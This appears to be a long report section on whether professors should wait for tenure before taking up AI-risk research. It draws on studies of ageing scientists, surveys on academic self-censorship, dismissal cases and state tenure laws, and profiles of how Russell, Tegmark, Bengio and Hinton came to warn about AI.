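Professors who wait for tenure before changing direction are also older when they begin the new work. *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* (Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, *Science*, May 2026) is a study of 12.5 million scientists active between 1960 and 2020. According to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), the researchers found that scientists make more novel combinations of earlier work as their careers go on, but produce less work that replaces established ideas, which the researchers call "disruptive" work.

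The first half of that result weakens the case that tenure causes the rise in novelty. If scientists worldwide, most of whom have never been on the American tenure track, cite more unusual combinations as they get older, American professors would probably do so after tenure even if tenure had no effect. This would also explain why novelty rises gradually, without a break at the tenure decision.

To measure disruption, Cui and colleagues looked at whether later papers cite a paper without citing its sources. The index is

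*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

where *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*ⱼ is the number that cite both, and *n*ₖ is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that everyone cites the paper and nobody goes back to what came before it. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the top 10 percent on this index fell sharply with time in every field.

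Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think the index measures little more than citation habits. If only three later papers build on a paper, two citing it without its sources and one citing both, it gets a respectable score of (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The two researchers added the missing labels to a chart of countries in the *Science* article and found that the most disruptive were Iraq and Nigeria, where more than 55 percent of papers had a positive score. The figure for China was 27 percent, although its scientists had been publishing for about as long on average. Few people would conclude that Iraq produces the world's most disruptive science. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may instead reflect the circumstances of small or poorly funded research systems, or authors replacing international references with local ones.

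This is a serious objection to ranking countries, but it is less decisive about individuals, because the fall with age appears within every field. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined the pattern in more than 15 million papers using several other indices, and the measures related to disruption again fell most steeply with academic age. All of these indices also come from citations, so they can't answer the complaint that citations are the wrong thing to count, but we can say with some confidence that older scientists cite differently.

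Cui and colleagues also blame the end of mandatory retirement in American universities in 1994. They found that American scientists then began citing older work than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was about three or four months and was statistically significant in only two years. References had been getting older in both countries for decades, and their average age from 1995 to 2024 was almost identical, at 10.0 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, and none scores higher on disruption than the United States. This evidence gives little reason to think that tenure holds science back by keeping old professors in their jobs.

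For someone deciding whether to wait, the size of the effect matters more than its direction. Steimer reports that the average age of a scientist's references rises by about one month per year of career, so waiting six years would add about six months. That might be a handicap in a subject that changes as fast as AI, but it is too small to ruin the work of someone who waited. Some research on AI risk may also suit older academics, because it combines machine learning with ideas from economics, philosophy or the history of other dangerous technologies, and the ability to combine ideas this way seems to grow with experience.

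A more worrying possibility is that senior professors become hostile to other people's new ideas. Evans told Steimer that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Citation records alone can't show that, but Evans plausibly suggests that famous scholars keep to their old work because, like ageing musicians, they find that the audience wants the old hits. A machine learning professor known for one method will keep getting invitations to talk about it, and would have to decline some to make time for AI risk.

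The saying that science advances "one funeral at a time" dates to 1950, according to Pittwire (2026), a University of Pittsburgh publication. It doesn't hold everywhere. Bao and colleagues cite historical work that found senior geologists accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates, faster than their juniors did. They suggest that the senior scientists may have had broader experience, or less to lose by changing their minds. Defenders of tenure would hope for the second explanation. But the geologists could check the theory against measurements of the Earth, while professors wondering whether to take AI risk seriously had much less evidence until recently.

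## Whether tenured professors speak more freely

Publication records can't show which opinions professors keep to themselves. When researchers have asked academics whether they hold back, those with tenure have reported doing so almost as often as those without it. Records of who gets into trouble for speaking give slightly more support to the idea that tenure protects speech.

### Psychologists and their taboos

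In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) compared tenured and untenured psychology professors. They first interviewed 41 people with doctorates in psychology or related subjects about which research conclusions were taboo, and drew up ten statements from the answers. These included the claims that genes explain a non-trivial part of racial differences in intelligence test scores and that transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities to take an anonymous survey. Only 470 responded, about 10 percent.

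For each statement, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how reluctant they would feel about sharing their beliefs if the topic came up in a professional setting, such as a conference. They also rated the risk of various consequences of sharing their views openly. Clark and colleagues inferred tenure from rank, counting 312 associate, full and emeritus professors as tenured and the other 107 as untenured.

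| Average score, from 0 to 100 | Tenured | Untenured |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to share their beliefs | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Perceived risk of dismissal | 16.8 | 20.4 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two groups didn't differ on any other consequence either. About six in ten respondents saw at least some risk of losing their jobs if they said what they believed.

Dismissal still worried them least. Their worry averaged 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by colleagues, and 53 for insulting labels. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure makes so little difference because it doesn't protect professors from what they fear most. Tenured professors have also spent longer in the profession and still need their colleagues' good opinion for publications, awards and invitations to speak.

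Professors may overestimate the danger. In the survey, Clark and colleagues asked them what they would do to a peer who proposed a genetic or evolutionary explanation for certain racial or gender differences. Support for firing the person averaged 6 out of 100, and support for ostracism averaged 15. Respondents also had a low opinion of people who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds. Clark and colleagues think a vocal minority may have created a hostile climate that the silent majority dislikes. This is only partly reassuring, because one hostile referee can be enough to get a paper rejected.

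With only 107 untenured respondents, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The results are consistent with a true gap of about five points in reluctance, in either direction, and with a gap of nine points in the fear of dismissal. The tenured group also excludes anyone who spoke rashly as an assistant professor and lost the job. If bold people are less likely to get tenure, tenured professors could be naturally more cautious than their juniors, and tenure might make them bolder without the averages showing it.

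### A larger survey with a small gap

FIRE's 2024 survey covered many more fields. Honeycutt emailed 112,510 academics at 55 universities and got 6,269 responses, a rate of 5.6 percent. The survey defined self-censorship as refraining from sharing views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences, so ordinary politeness shouldn't count. In every professional setting, untenured academics were more likely than tenured ones to expect to censor themselves. FIRE gave figures for some of these gaps in a press release, *Only 20% of university faculty say a conservative would fit in well* (2024). The overall percentages below come from the full list of answers that FIRE (2024) published.

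| Behaviour | All faculty | Gap between untenured and tenured |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding political beliefs from other faculty to keep a job, at least occasionally | 28% | 9 points |
| Likely to self-censor in email, on social media or elsewhere online | 56% | 5 points |
| Likely to self-censor in classroom lectures and discussions | 42% | 5 points |
| Likely to self-censor in talks, interviews and writing for a general audience | 41% | Untenured higher |
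| Likely to self-censor in academic publications | 27% | Untenured higher |
| Likely to self-censor in choosing research topics | 20% | Untenured higher |

The 9-point gap is on the question that mentions keeping a job, and tenure ought to relieve the fear of losing one. The 5-point gaps are small compared with the amount of self-censorship. If 58 percent of untenured academics and 53 percent of tenured ones censor themselves online, tenure would free only about one in twelve of the untenured academics who now hold back, even if it caused the whole difference.

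An earlier FIRE survey of nearly 1,500 academics found a wider gap. In that survey, 42 percent of untenured respondents and 31 percent of tenured respondents censored themselves, according to *Significant Amount of Faculty Today Self-Censor Due to Fears of Reprisal* in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. FIRE is a campaigning group with an interest in finding a lot of self-censorship, but it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits of tenure.

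The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The psychology survey is too small to rule out a gap like the one FIRE found. FIRE also asked about views in general, while Clark and colleagues chose subjects on which speaking up could bring social penalties at any rank.

The untenured groups probably differed too. FIRE's included people outside the tenure track, some of whom a university can drop by not renewing a contract. Clark and colleagues suggest that being on the tenure track may relieve some of the fear, and that tenure itself may add little. If so, part of FIRE's gap comes from people who will never be considered for tenure. Someone deciding whether to postpone research on AI risk needs to know how much an assistant professor's behaviour changes on getting tenure, but neither survey followed anyone through the tenure process.

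### What professors expect of each other

*Is tenure justified?* (2007), by Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson, compares professors by rank, which comes closer to showing whether tenured professors speak more freely. They asked 1,004 randomly selected professors at top-ranked American institutions how colleagues would typically respond to a series of hypothetical dilemmas, in which a colleague wanted to teach an unpopular course, research a controversial topic or report wrongdoing.

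The respondents expected full professors to insist on their academic freedom more often than anyone junior to them, including associate professors who already had tenure. Promotion to full professor predicted boldness better than tenure did. The respondents also thought other people were more likely to use their academic freedom than they were.

A plausible explanation is that an associate professor still needs colleagues' votes for the next promotion, while a full professor needs very little from them. But the study measured opinions about colleagues, which may partly reflect a stereotype of older professors as fearless. If people on average think their colleagues are braver than they are themselves, they must be misjudging either their colleagues or themselves.

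If the respondents were right about rank, people advised to wait for tenure will wait longer than that advice implies. The assistant professor in the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of tenure if they start on AI risk at once, which gives an expected 24 years of work on it. A more cautious colleague who waited for promotion to full professor, six years after tenure, would have 24 years left, so waiting would break even only if it made both tenure and the later promotion certain. Kahneman's advice to hold off until "quite a bit later" than tenure would have much the same effect.

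In *Tenure and academic freedom* (2007), a reply to critics, Ceci and colleagues accept that tenure has many important benefits but deny that fostering academic freedom is one of them. That conclusion seems too strong for a study of hypothetical cases. A professor who has never needed the protection of tenure might still value it if a newspaper calls the dean.

### Who gets punished for speaking

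FIRE also keeps a database of attempts to get academics investigated or punished for constitutionally protected speech. In *Academic Inequities*, Howell (2021) analysed the incidents since 2015 by tenure status. Universities dismissed 13 percent of the tenured academics involved (32 of 240) and 39 percent of the untenured ones (71 of 184). They were also about twice as likely to issue a statement supporting a tenured academic as an untenured one. Tenure therefore seems to help a great deal once a controversy starts.

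Tenured academics made up 24 percent of American faculty but 56 percent of the people in the database of these controversies. Combining the two sets of figures shows that they accounted for 31 percent of the dismissals, so a tenured academic was slightly more likely than an untenured one to lose a job this way.

This is what we would expect if tenure made people bolder, and is some of the better evidence that it does. But it could also be because tenured professors are more prominent, and because FIRE found most of its cases in the press, which is unlikely to notice when a college quietly doesn't rehire a part-time lecturer.

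More recent cases show the same pattern. Burgess (2025), in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think*, counted 48 academics in FIRE's database who lost a job or a job offer after incidents in 2023 and 2024. Thirteen had tenure. Three of those resigned without a reported sanction, and three kept their posts but lost offers from other universities. Universities reportedly fired six of the remaining seven, and the other retired under pressure. The US has about half a million full-time academics.

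Burgess thinks political speech plausibly played a part in four of those seven cases. Millsaps College fired James Bowley after he emailed students to cancel a class to "mourn and process this racist fascist country" following the 2024 election. Amanda Stanford left Wingate University after posting jokes about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. Ohio Northern University dismissed Scott Gerber, officially over collegiality. Gerber said the reason was his criticism of the university's diversity policies, but a court ruled for the university. Katherine Franke retired from Columbia University after it investigated her remarks about former Israeli soldiers on campus. None of the four cases concerned AI.

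According to Burgess, the academics most at risk include those who are on renewable contracts, work at a religious college, have a borderline case for tenure, or have broken an unrelated rule that gives the university a pretext. People looking for a new job are also exposed, since a search committee can reject a candidate over an opinion much more easily than a dean can fire a professor for one. A professor who warns about AI may therefore be safe in their current post but find it harder to move to another.

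Noncitizens who speak out now also risk their immigration status. In 2025 the federal government deported or tried to deport several foreign students and researchers, in some cases with no publicly known charge beyond pro-Palestinian speech or activism. AI departments employ many people from abroad, and tenure doesn't protect their visas.

Burgess also argues that taking risks is more rewarding than academics think, because a few papers receive a very large share of all citations. Suppose a typical paper gets 10 citations, a fairly weak one 5 and a fairly strong one 20. A bold project that is equally likely to be weak or strong would average 12.5 citations, more than the 10 for a safe project that is certain to be typical.

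This works if the researcher cares about the average. An assistant professor who needs at least eight citations to satisfy a committee should choose the safe project, because the bold one falls short half the time. It also depends on colleagues giving the bold project a fair hearing. If their dismissiveness cuts its chance of doing well to one in four, its average drops to 8.75 citations. In this example, the bold project is better on average only if its chance of success is above one in three.

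Burgess expects the largest rewards to go to views that are taboo inside universities but welcome outside them. Warnings about AI have had some of that appeal, as the sales of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* showed. But the readers and speaking invitations that such success brings count for little in a tenure decision.

### State laws on review and dismissal

Past dismissals are now a less reliable guide because several states have changed tenure rules at their public universities. *The Law of Tenure in the Era of Trump*, a survey of laws and court cases, traces the trend to Wisconsin in 2015 and reports that at least seven states considered measures against tenure in 2025.

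| State | Year | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2023 | Kept tenure after the state Senate had voted to end it for new appointees, but wrote grounds for dismissal and regular reviews into law |
| Indiana | 2024 | Made "intellectual diversity" a condition for getting and keeping tenure |
| Ohio | 2025 | Annual evaluations; failing two in three years leads to a review that can end in dismissal |
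| North Dakota | 2025 | A review every five years, with possible dismissal for an unsatisfactory result |
| Tennessee | 2026 | One senior official can suspend or dismiss a professor over alleged misconduct |

The Ohio and North Dakota rules described in the American Historical Association's *Defending Faculty Tenure and Due Process* threaten slow research more than outspokenness. In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages exploration, and a review every five years can bring that threat back for professors who already have tenure. A theorist with a long project might have no results at the first review and few at the second. A sensible committee would make allowances, but the professor can't be sure the committee will be sensible.

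Ohio also evaluates professors on whether they demonstrate "intellectual diversity", which the law defines as varied perspectives on a wide range of public policy issues. A professor who teaches AI policy would therefore be wise to assign some writers who think the danger is exaggerated. That would probably improve the course, but it is odd that a professor's job could depend on it.

Tennessee's law is a more direct threat to speech. Scholars at Risk (2026), which monitors attacks on academics, reports that a university's chief executive or chief academic officer can now act alone on an allegation of misconduct, and that the law doesn't define misconduct. According to Inside Higher Ed's *What to Do After the Anti-Tenure Law Passes* (2026), the law also removes other academics from misconduct cases and deletes the section of state law that set out hearings for tenured faculty. Much of tenure's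 protection comes from those procedures. Other states also acted that spring, and *New State Laws Land Blows Against Shared Governance, Tenure* (Quinn, 2026) summarizes major legislation from nine states.

These laws don't apply to many of the leading AI departments, since MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon are private universities. The University of Texas at Austin, which is also strong in computer science, is public. The First Amendment still limits what public universities, like any state employer, can do to professors who speak as citizens. At a private university, protection depends mostly on the professor's contract.

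### Dismissals in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, several universities tried to dismiss tenured professors for public statements, some made after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that September. The University of South Dakota tried to dismiss Michael Hook, an art professor who had called Kirk a Nazi on Facebook. A federal judge blocked the dismissal, and the university dropped the case.

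Austin Peay State University in Tennessee fired the theatre professor Darren Michael for sharing an old headline about Kirk's views on gun deaths. The university later reinstated him, agreed to pay $500,000 and expressed regret for not following its procedure for dismissing tenured staff. A few months afterwards, Tennessee removed its hearing procedures from state law.

Texas State University fired the historian Thomas Alter over remarks at a socialist conference. A court ordered the university to reinstate him temporarily, but the university held a hearing and confirmed the dismissal in October 2025. In California, an arbitrator reinstated Kil.

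Three of these four professors kept or recovered their jobs, but only after a court case, arbitration or a settlement. The prospect of months of legal trouble may be enough to deter a professor from making a controversial statement, even if the university would probably lose. None of the four cases involved AI, and there seems to be no documented case of a university dismissing a tenured professor for warning about catastrophic AI risk.

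### Taboo and ridicule

The absence of such cases doesn't show that tenure has protected people who warn about AI, because their colleagues have more often laughed at them than tried to get them fired.

The surveys mostly covered moral and political subjects. Opponents of research on race and intelligence often think it is harmful and nobody should do it, which leads to petitions and investigations. Tenure gives some protection against these. A machine learning professor who thinks AI risk is science fiction usually doesn't want to silence people who talk about it, and just concludes that they aren't very good at machine learning. They may then get a lukewarm reference, lecture to an empty room or lose a student to another supervisor, and they may never find out why.

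FIRE's survey suggests that open pressure is rare, even on political subjects. In it, 85 percent of academics said their administration had never pressed them to avoid controversial research, and 79 percent said the same of other faculty. Only 1.6 percent reported being disciplined for their research. A Columbia professor told Honeycutt that the real fear was being quietly blacklisted, because "everything happens through gossip and collusion".

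It is hard to say whether ridicule silences tenured professors more or less than moral outrage does. Ostracism was among the psychologists' greatest fears, and being thought a crank is a mild form of it. But nobody attacks a professor's students as accomplices because the professor believes in an unlikely catastrophe. FIRE's list of 19 subjects that might be difficult to discuss openly on campus didn't include AI. The closest comparison is climate change, which is also a forecast of disaster based on technical arguments. Only 21 percent of respondents found it difficult to discuss, compared with 70 percent for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but most of climate scientists' colleagues have long agreed with them.

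For nine of the ten taboo statements, the psychologists most confident that the statement was true were also the most reluctant to share their beliefs. Anyone judging opinion in the field by what people say at conferences would therefore underestimate support for the taboo view. This finding probably does apply to machine learning. If professors who worry about AI keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, each will think the worry is rarer than it is and will have more reason to keep quiet.

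Burgess describes this as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does what is individually safest and everyone ends up worse off. The more academics speak openly about a difficult topic, the less outrageous it seems and the safer it becomes for the next person. Open letters speed this up, because hundreds of people can sign on the same day and no one has to go first. A tenured signatory risks less than a junior one, and a well-known signatory reassures others more.

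AI risk may also become more like the topics in the surveys. Burgess finds that pressure from the political right tends to come from outside the university, often from politicians, while pressure from the left tends to come from inside it. A professor who calls for limits on AI may come to be seen as taking a side in a political argument over regulation. Legislators and donors could then become a bigger problem than scornful colleagues, and legal protection would matter much more than it has so far.

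### Researchers at AI companies

Even weakened tenure gives professors much more freedom to speak than company researchers have. A professor can normally send a paper to a journal without asking anyone at the university. At AI companies, papers often have to pass the kind of review the former OpenAI employee described.

Google adopted a similar practice in 2020, when it told researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on certain sensitive topics. Managers asked some researchers to make their papers sound more positive about the company's technology.

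A company can restrict what researchers say even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after journalists reported it. American companies can also generally dismiss staff at will, without the kind of hearing a tenured professor would get.

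Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers. A paper might reveal a trade secret or describe a weakness in a model that criminals could exploit. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has withheld a result for one of those reasons or because it was embarrassing.

Company researchers also know things that professors don't, because they can study unreleased models and see how the company responds when a safety test goes badly. They have the best evidence about current systems but often the least freedom to discuss it. A tenured professor is free to say that a company is behaving recklessly, but may have only published papers and rumours to go on.

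### Professors who depend on company money

Some tenured professors still depend on AI companies. A company may pay for a research project, provide computing power, give early access to a model or hire a group's students. It can influence what professors say without threatening anyone, because it can decline to renew the arrangement. A professor may then be unable to prove that an opinion was the reason, as with an untenured lecturer whose contract runs out.

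How risky it is to speak out depends on the opinion. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so a professor who says in general terms that advanced AI could be catastrophic is unlikely to lose the companies' support. It would be riskier to say that one company's latest model is unsafe, that its safety tests are inadequate, or that governments should stop it from training the next one. These specific claims are also more useful to the public.

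The danger is greatest for experimenters who need large models. A professor whose whole laboratory relies on one company's computing credits could lose several years of research, and the students would suffer too. Taking money from several sources reduces the problem, as does public funding when it is available.

Joint posts create a more direct conflict. Yann LeCun was for many years both a professor at New York University and the chief AI scientist at Meta. These posts give professors access to a company's computers and models and a much larger income. But the university's promise not to punish opinions doesn't bind the company, and if the company pays most of the salary, losing that post could hurt more than losing the professorship. Hinton, who worked at Google while holding a position at Toronto, resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering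 how it would affect the company.

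## Senior professors who took up AI risk late in their careers

Hinton was 75 when he left Google to speak freely about AI, 36 years after he first became a full professor. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark had also had tenure for more than a decade before they began warning of a catastrophe. This suggests that fear for their jobs was not what had kept these four quiet, since we would expect them to have spoken up soon after getting tenure.

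| | Russell | Tegmark | Bengio | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured by | About 1993 | 2003 | About 2000 | 1987 |
| First sustained public statement | Talk in London, November 2013 | Joint article, April 2014 | Letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | Newspaper interview, May 2023 |
| Gap | 20 years | 11 years | 23 years | 36 years |
| Age | 51 | 46 | 59 | 75 |
| Job at the time | Professor at Berkeley | Professor at MIT | Professor at Montreal | Emeritus professor at Toronto, leaving Google |
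| Main reason given | Success in AI could be the biggest event in history, and the field was ignoring it | Dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction could be a terrible mistake | ChatGPT and GPT-4 made human-level AI look much closer | AI might soon be more intelligent than people |
| Known cost | Some hostility | None documented | Months of distress, a misleading headline | The Google job, months of poor sleep |

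A statement on AI risk counts as sustained if the person followed it with continuing public work on the subject. Biographies usually list academic posts without saying when the person got tenure. Russell joined Berkeley in 1986, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Stuart Russell OBE FRS*, and Bengio joined the University of Montreal in 1993. Their tenure dates are estimates that assume a seven-year probation, the longest the AAUP allows, so the actual gaps between tenure and their sustained statements may be a few years longer.

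### Stuart Russell

Russell wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, and the first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on how to keep control of advanced AI, that the section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that when the first edition came out, people in AI weren't thinking much about the question, probably because success seemed too far away. By 2010 many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but most of them were outside the field. By 2013 Russell thought that what happens if AI succeeds was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

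Russell first presented these ideas in public that November, at an art gallery in south London, to an audience of mostly retired people with no scientific training. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilization had said it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He said people would panic at that news, yet they were hardly reacting to the prospect of superintelligent AI. The gallery was a comfortable place to try out an argument that other AI researchers might find silly, though Russell doesn't say he was avoiding his colleagues, and he had been safe from dismissal for about 20 years.

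The speed of AI progress seems to have been a large part of why Stuart Russell changed his mind. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, summarises his early argument. He argued that AI research was accelerating and that senior researchers had become much more optimistic about it within a few years, so people should be correspondingly more worried about the dangers.

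In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter asking researchers to make AI beneficial as well as powerful. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading researchers. By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for grants from a fund that Elon Musk, another signatory, had financed. Evidently many academics were willing to work on the subject once it had funding and the support of a respected figure.

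Russell also changed his research. In 2014, during a sabbatical in Paris, he was listening to a choral piece by Samuel Barber on the Metro when he realized that AI should improve the quality of human experience, but that a machine doesn't know what that is, he told de Quetteville in *Will AI rule the world*. The usual approach gives a machine a fixed goal and rewards it for reaching that goal. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, learn it by watching them, and ask before acting. A machine that sees someone make coffee every morning, for example, should infer that they value coffee. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum, he says he has spent the last decade on the problem of control.

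A senior professor used a secure job and a sabbatical to start a long project that might have failed, which is roughly what defenders of tenure hope for. His case is weaker evidence that he needed tenure to speak, because his public position kept changing while his job security stayed the same. In the early article, he said that regulating basic research would be misguided and that the field should change its goals instead. By 2023 he wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. In February 2026 he called on governments to put the brakes on an "arms race" between AI companies, according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026).

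Russell's career doesn't appear to have suffered much. He told de Quetteville that people sometimes tell him to take his hands off the keyboard because he is endangering humanity, which is a complaint about AI research in general. He went on to win one of the field's main research awards in 2022, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2025.

### Max Tegmark

Tegmark came to AI risk as a physicist. In April 2014 he, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek published an article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

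Tenure and a post at MIT seem to have made Tegmark more open about his speculative interests. They don't explain why he turned to AI when he did, since he had already held tenure for 11 years and could have pursued many other strange questions. As a physicist, he had less to lose than most AI researchers, because he hadn't built the technology and his grants didn't depend on people who had.

Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Russell, Bengio and Hinton signed the statement, which had passed 100,000 signatures by that November, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). In May 2026 scientists met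 in Singapore to discuss AI safety research, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Tegmark, Russell and Bengio on its steering committee.

### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio has given the most detailed account of changing his mind. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he says that for most of his career he gave little thought to how people might misuse his research, because its results fell so far short of human abilities. As companies took up AI in the 2010s, he became interested in its effects on society. He helped produce a declaration on responsible AI and worked on discrimination and regulation, but catastrophic risk remained a side issue for him.

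Yoshua Bengio read *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument. The publisher printed his endorsement, in which he called the book's subject a "fundamental challenge for humanity". He nevertheless kept working to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately, while "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes.

At the time he set the danger aside for several reasons. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He expected society to get large benefits long before any serious danger arose. He also assumed that such distant systems would work quite differently from current ones, so nobody could yet design safety measures for them.

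When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be, and GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning. He worried that the improvement had probably come from more computing power, training and data, without a fundamentally new design. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply some of the missing reasoning ability, and if it worked, human-level AI could be close. He now gave 90 percent odds that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. He signed the pause letter in spring 2023.

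Bengio doesn't mention fear of losing his job in this account, but writes that accepting the danger of AI was hard because it meant questioning the value of his life's work. People want to think of themselves as good, he writes, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. He told TIME that it was like believing you have acted well all your life and then being told you've been building a bomb. He also writes that he couldn't ignore what might happen to his 20-month-old grandchild.

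No employment contract protects anyone from that kind of discomfort. If anything, a long career makes it worse, since a professor with 35 years of successful AI research has more to regret than an assistant professor with three. Russell, however, told de Quetteville that realising his own field might endanger humanity was no great shock, because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child.

The known drawbacks for Bengio are personal. He calls social media debates on AI risk terribly polarising, and complains that the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he never said. His professional standing seems intact. *Main titles and distinctions*, on his website, lists him as a full professor at Montreal and as co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that even a 1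 percent chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him, and that researchers should therefore try several technical approaches.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was no longer a tenured professor when he spoke out. The University of Toronto lists him as emeritus from 2014, and the job he could lose was at Google, where he had worked half-time since 2013.

He said he hadn't resigned in order to criticise Google, the Daily Times reports, and he called the company a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Fortune (2023). Google is therefore unlikely to have been suppressing his views for years. More probably, he left soon after his views changed. He told the New York Times that he had previously expected AI to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or longer. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, he says chatbots weren't yet more intelligent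 than people as far as he could tell, but "I think they soon may be."

Part of Hinton's argument is that computers can share what they learn much faster than people can. Bengio, summarising a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge that May, writes that human speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. At that rate, it would take about 1,300 years to read aloud a neural network with 100 billion connections, each stored in 16 bits. A one-gigabit connection could copy the same network to another computer in less than half an hour. Many copies of an AI system can therefore learn from different data and pool the results, which people can't do. Hinton had studied both brains and artificial networks for decades, so he was well placed to notice this difference.

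The change upset Hinton, as it did Bengio. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he hadn't been able to sleep for months. He said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't quite realised because the aliens spoke very good English. Ten years earlier, Russell had also compared AI to aliens, but ones that were still 30 to 50 years away. Hinton also told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

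### Tenure and new evidence

The dates when the four professors went public about AI risk fit advances in AI much better than they fit tenure. The gaps between getting tenure and going public were 11, 20, 23 and 36 years, which show no pattern. Russell and Tegmark went public soon after AlexNet's success in 2012, and Tegmark's article came five months after Russell's talk. Bengio and Hinton went public soon after ChatGPT, and Hinton resigned about six weeks after the pause letter that Bengio signed. If Bengio and Hinton had each picked a month at random from the ten years up to mid-2023, the chance of their choices falling within two months of each other would have been only about 3 percent.

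The long gaps between tenure and taking up AI risk are weaker evidence than the clustering. A professor who took up AI risk a year after getting tenure wouldn't count as a late convert, so any list of late converts will show long gaps. This selection effect doesn't explain the clusters, but four people are a very small sample, and the members of each pair probably influenced each other.

Russell's textbook, which appeared within a few years of his getting tenure, is the best evidence for the theory that tenure lets people raise awkward questions. It ended with a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, and Russell would fit the theory if we counted that section as his first statement on the problem. But a few inconclusive pages in a textbook were unlikely to get anyone dismissed, and he then waited 18 years before giving a talk about the problem.

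In 2019 Bengio had tenure, had just won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and had read a book setting out the argument for AI risk by one of the most respected people in his field. He carried on as before. By spring 2023 he had the same job security and much the same fame, and he knew the same arguments. The main change was in what AI could do, and he signed the letter within months.

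New evidence can't be the whole explanation, because every AI researcher had access to ChatGPT and many didn't reach the same conclusion. Russell was convinced by 2013, before the striking result he mentioned to Quanta Magazine, in which a program learned within hours to play Atari games better than people. He needed less evidence than Bengio or Hinton. He had been asking since the 1990s what would happen if AI succeeded, so even a modest sign of progress gave him a reason to act.

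### Fame, age and persuasion

All four were prominent before they spoke about AI risk, and fame gives some of the same protection as tenure. A newspaper will print what a Turing Award winner thinks, and several universities would probably offer that person a job if their own became hostile. But fame doesn't explain why they spoke when they did, because it came years earlier. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook 18 years before he spoke, and Hinton and Bengio had shared their Turing Award four years before they did.

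Age may have played some part. An older researcher has less of a career left to damage, and Hinton could resign from Google at 75 without needing another job. Children and grandchildren may also make the future feel more personal, as they did for Bengio. But age doesn't explain why Bengio, at 59, spoke up in the same spring as Hinton. Russell and Tegmark had already done so in middle age.

Persuasion by other people seems more important. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Turing Award for work on reasoning about probability and causes. He wrote in an endorsement of *Human Compatible* that the book "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns. Pearl was in his eighties and had been a professor for decades. He also contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Others had been making similar arguments for years, so Russell's standing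 apparently mattered as well as his argument.

An endorsement on a book cover is weak evidence of a conversion, given that Bengio praised the same book and then carried on with his research for over three years. But Pearl's comment does support one argument for waiting, that a warning carries more weight when it comes from someone with a record in the field. Russell took much longer than six years to build his record, though, so an associate professor who has just received tenure won't have a comparable one.

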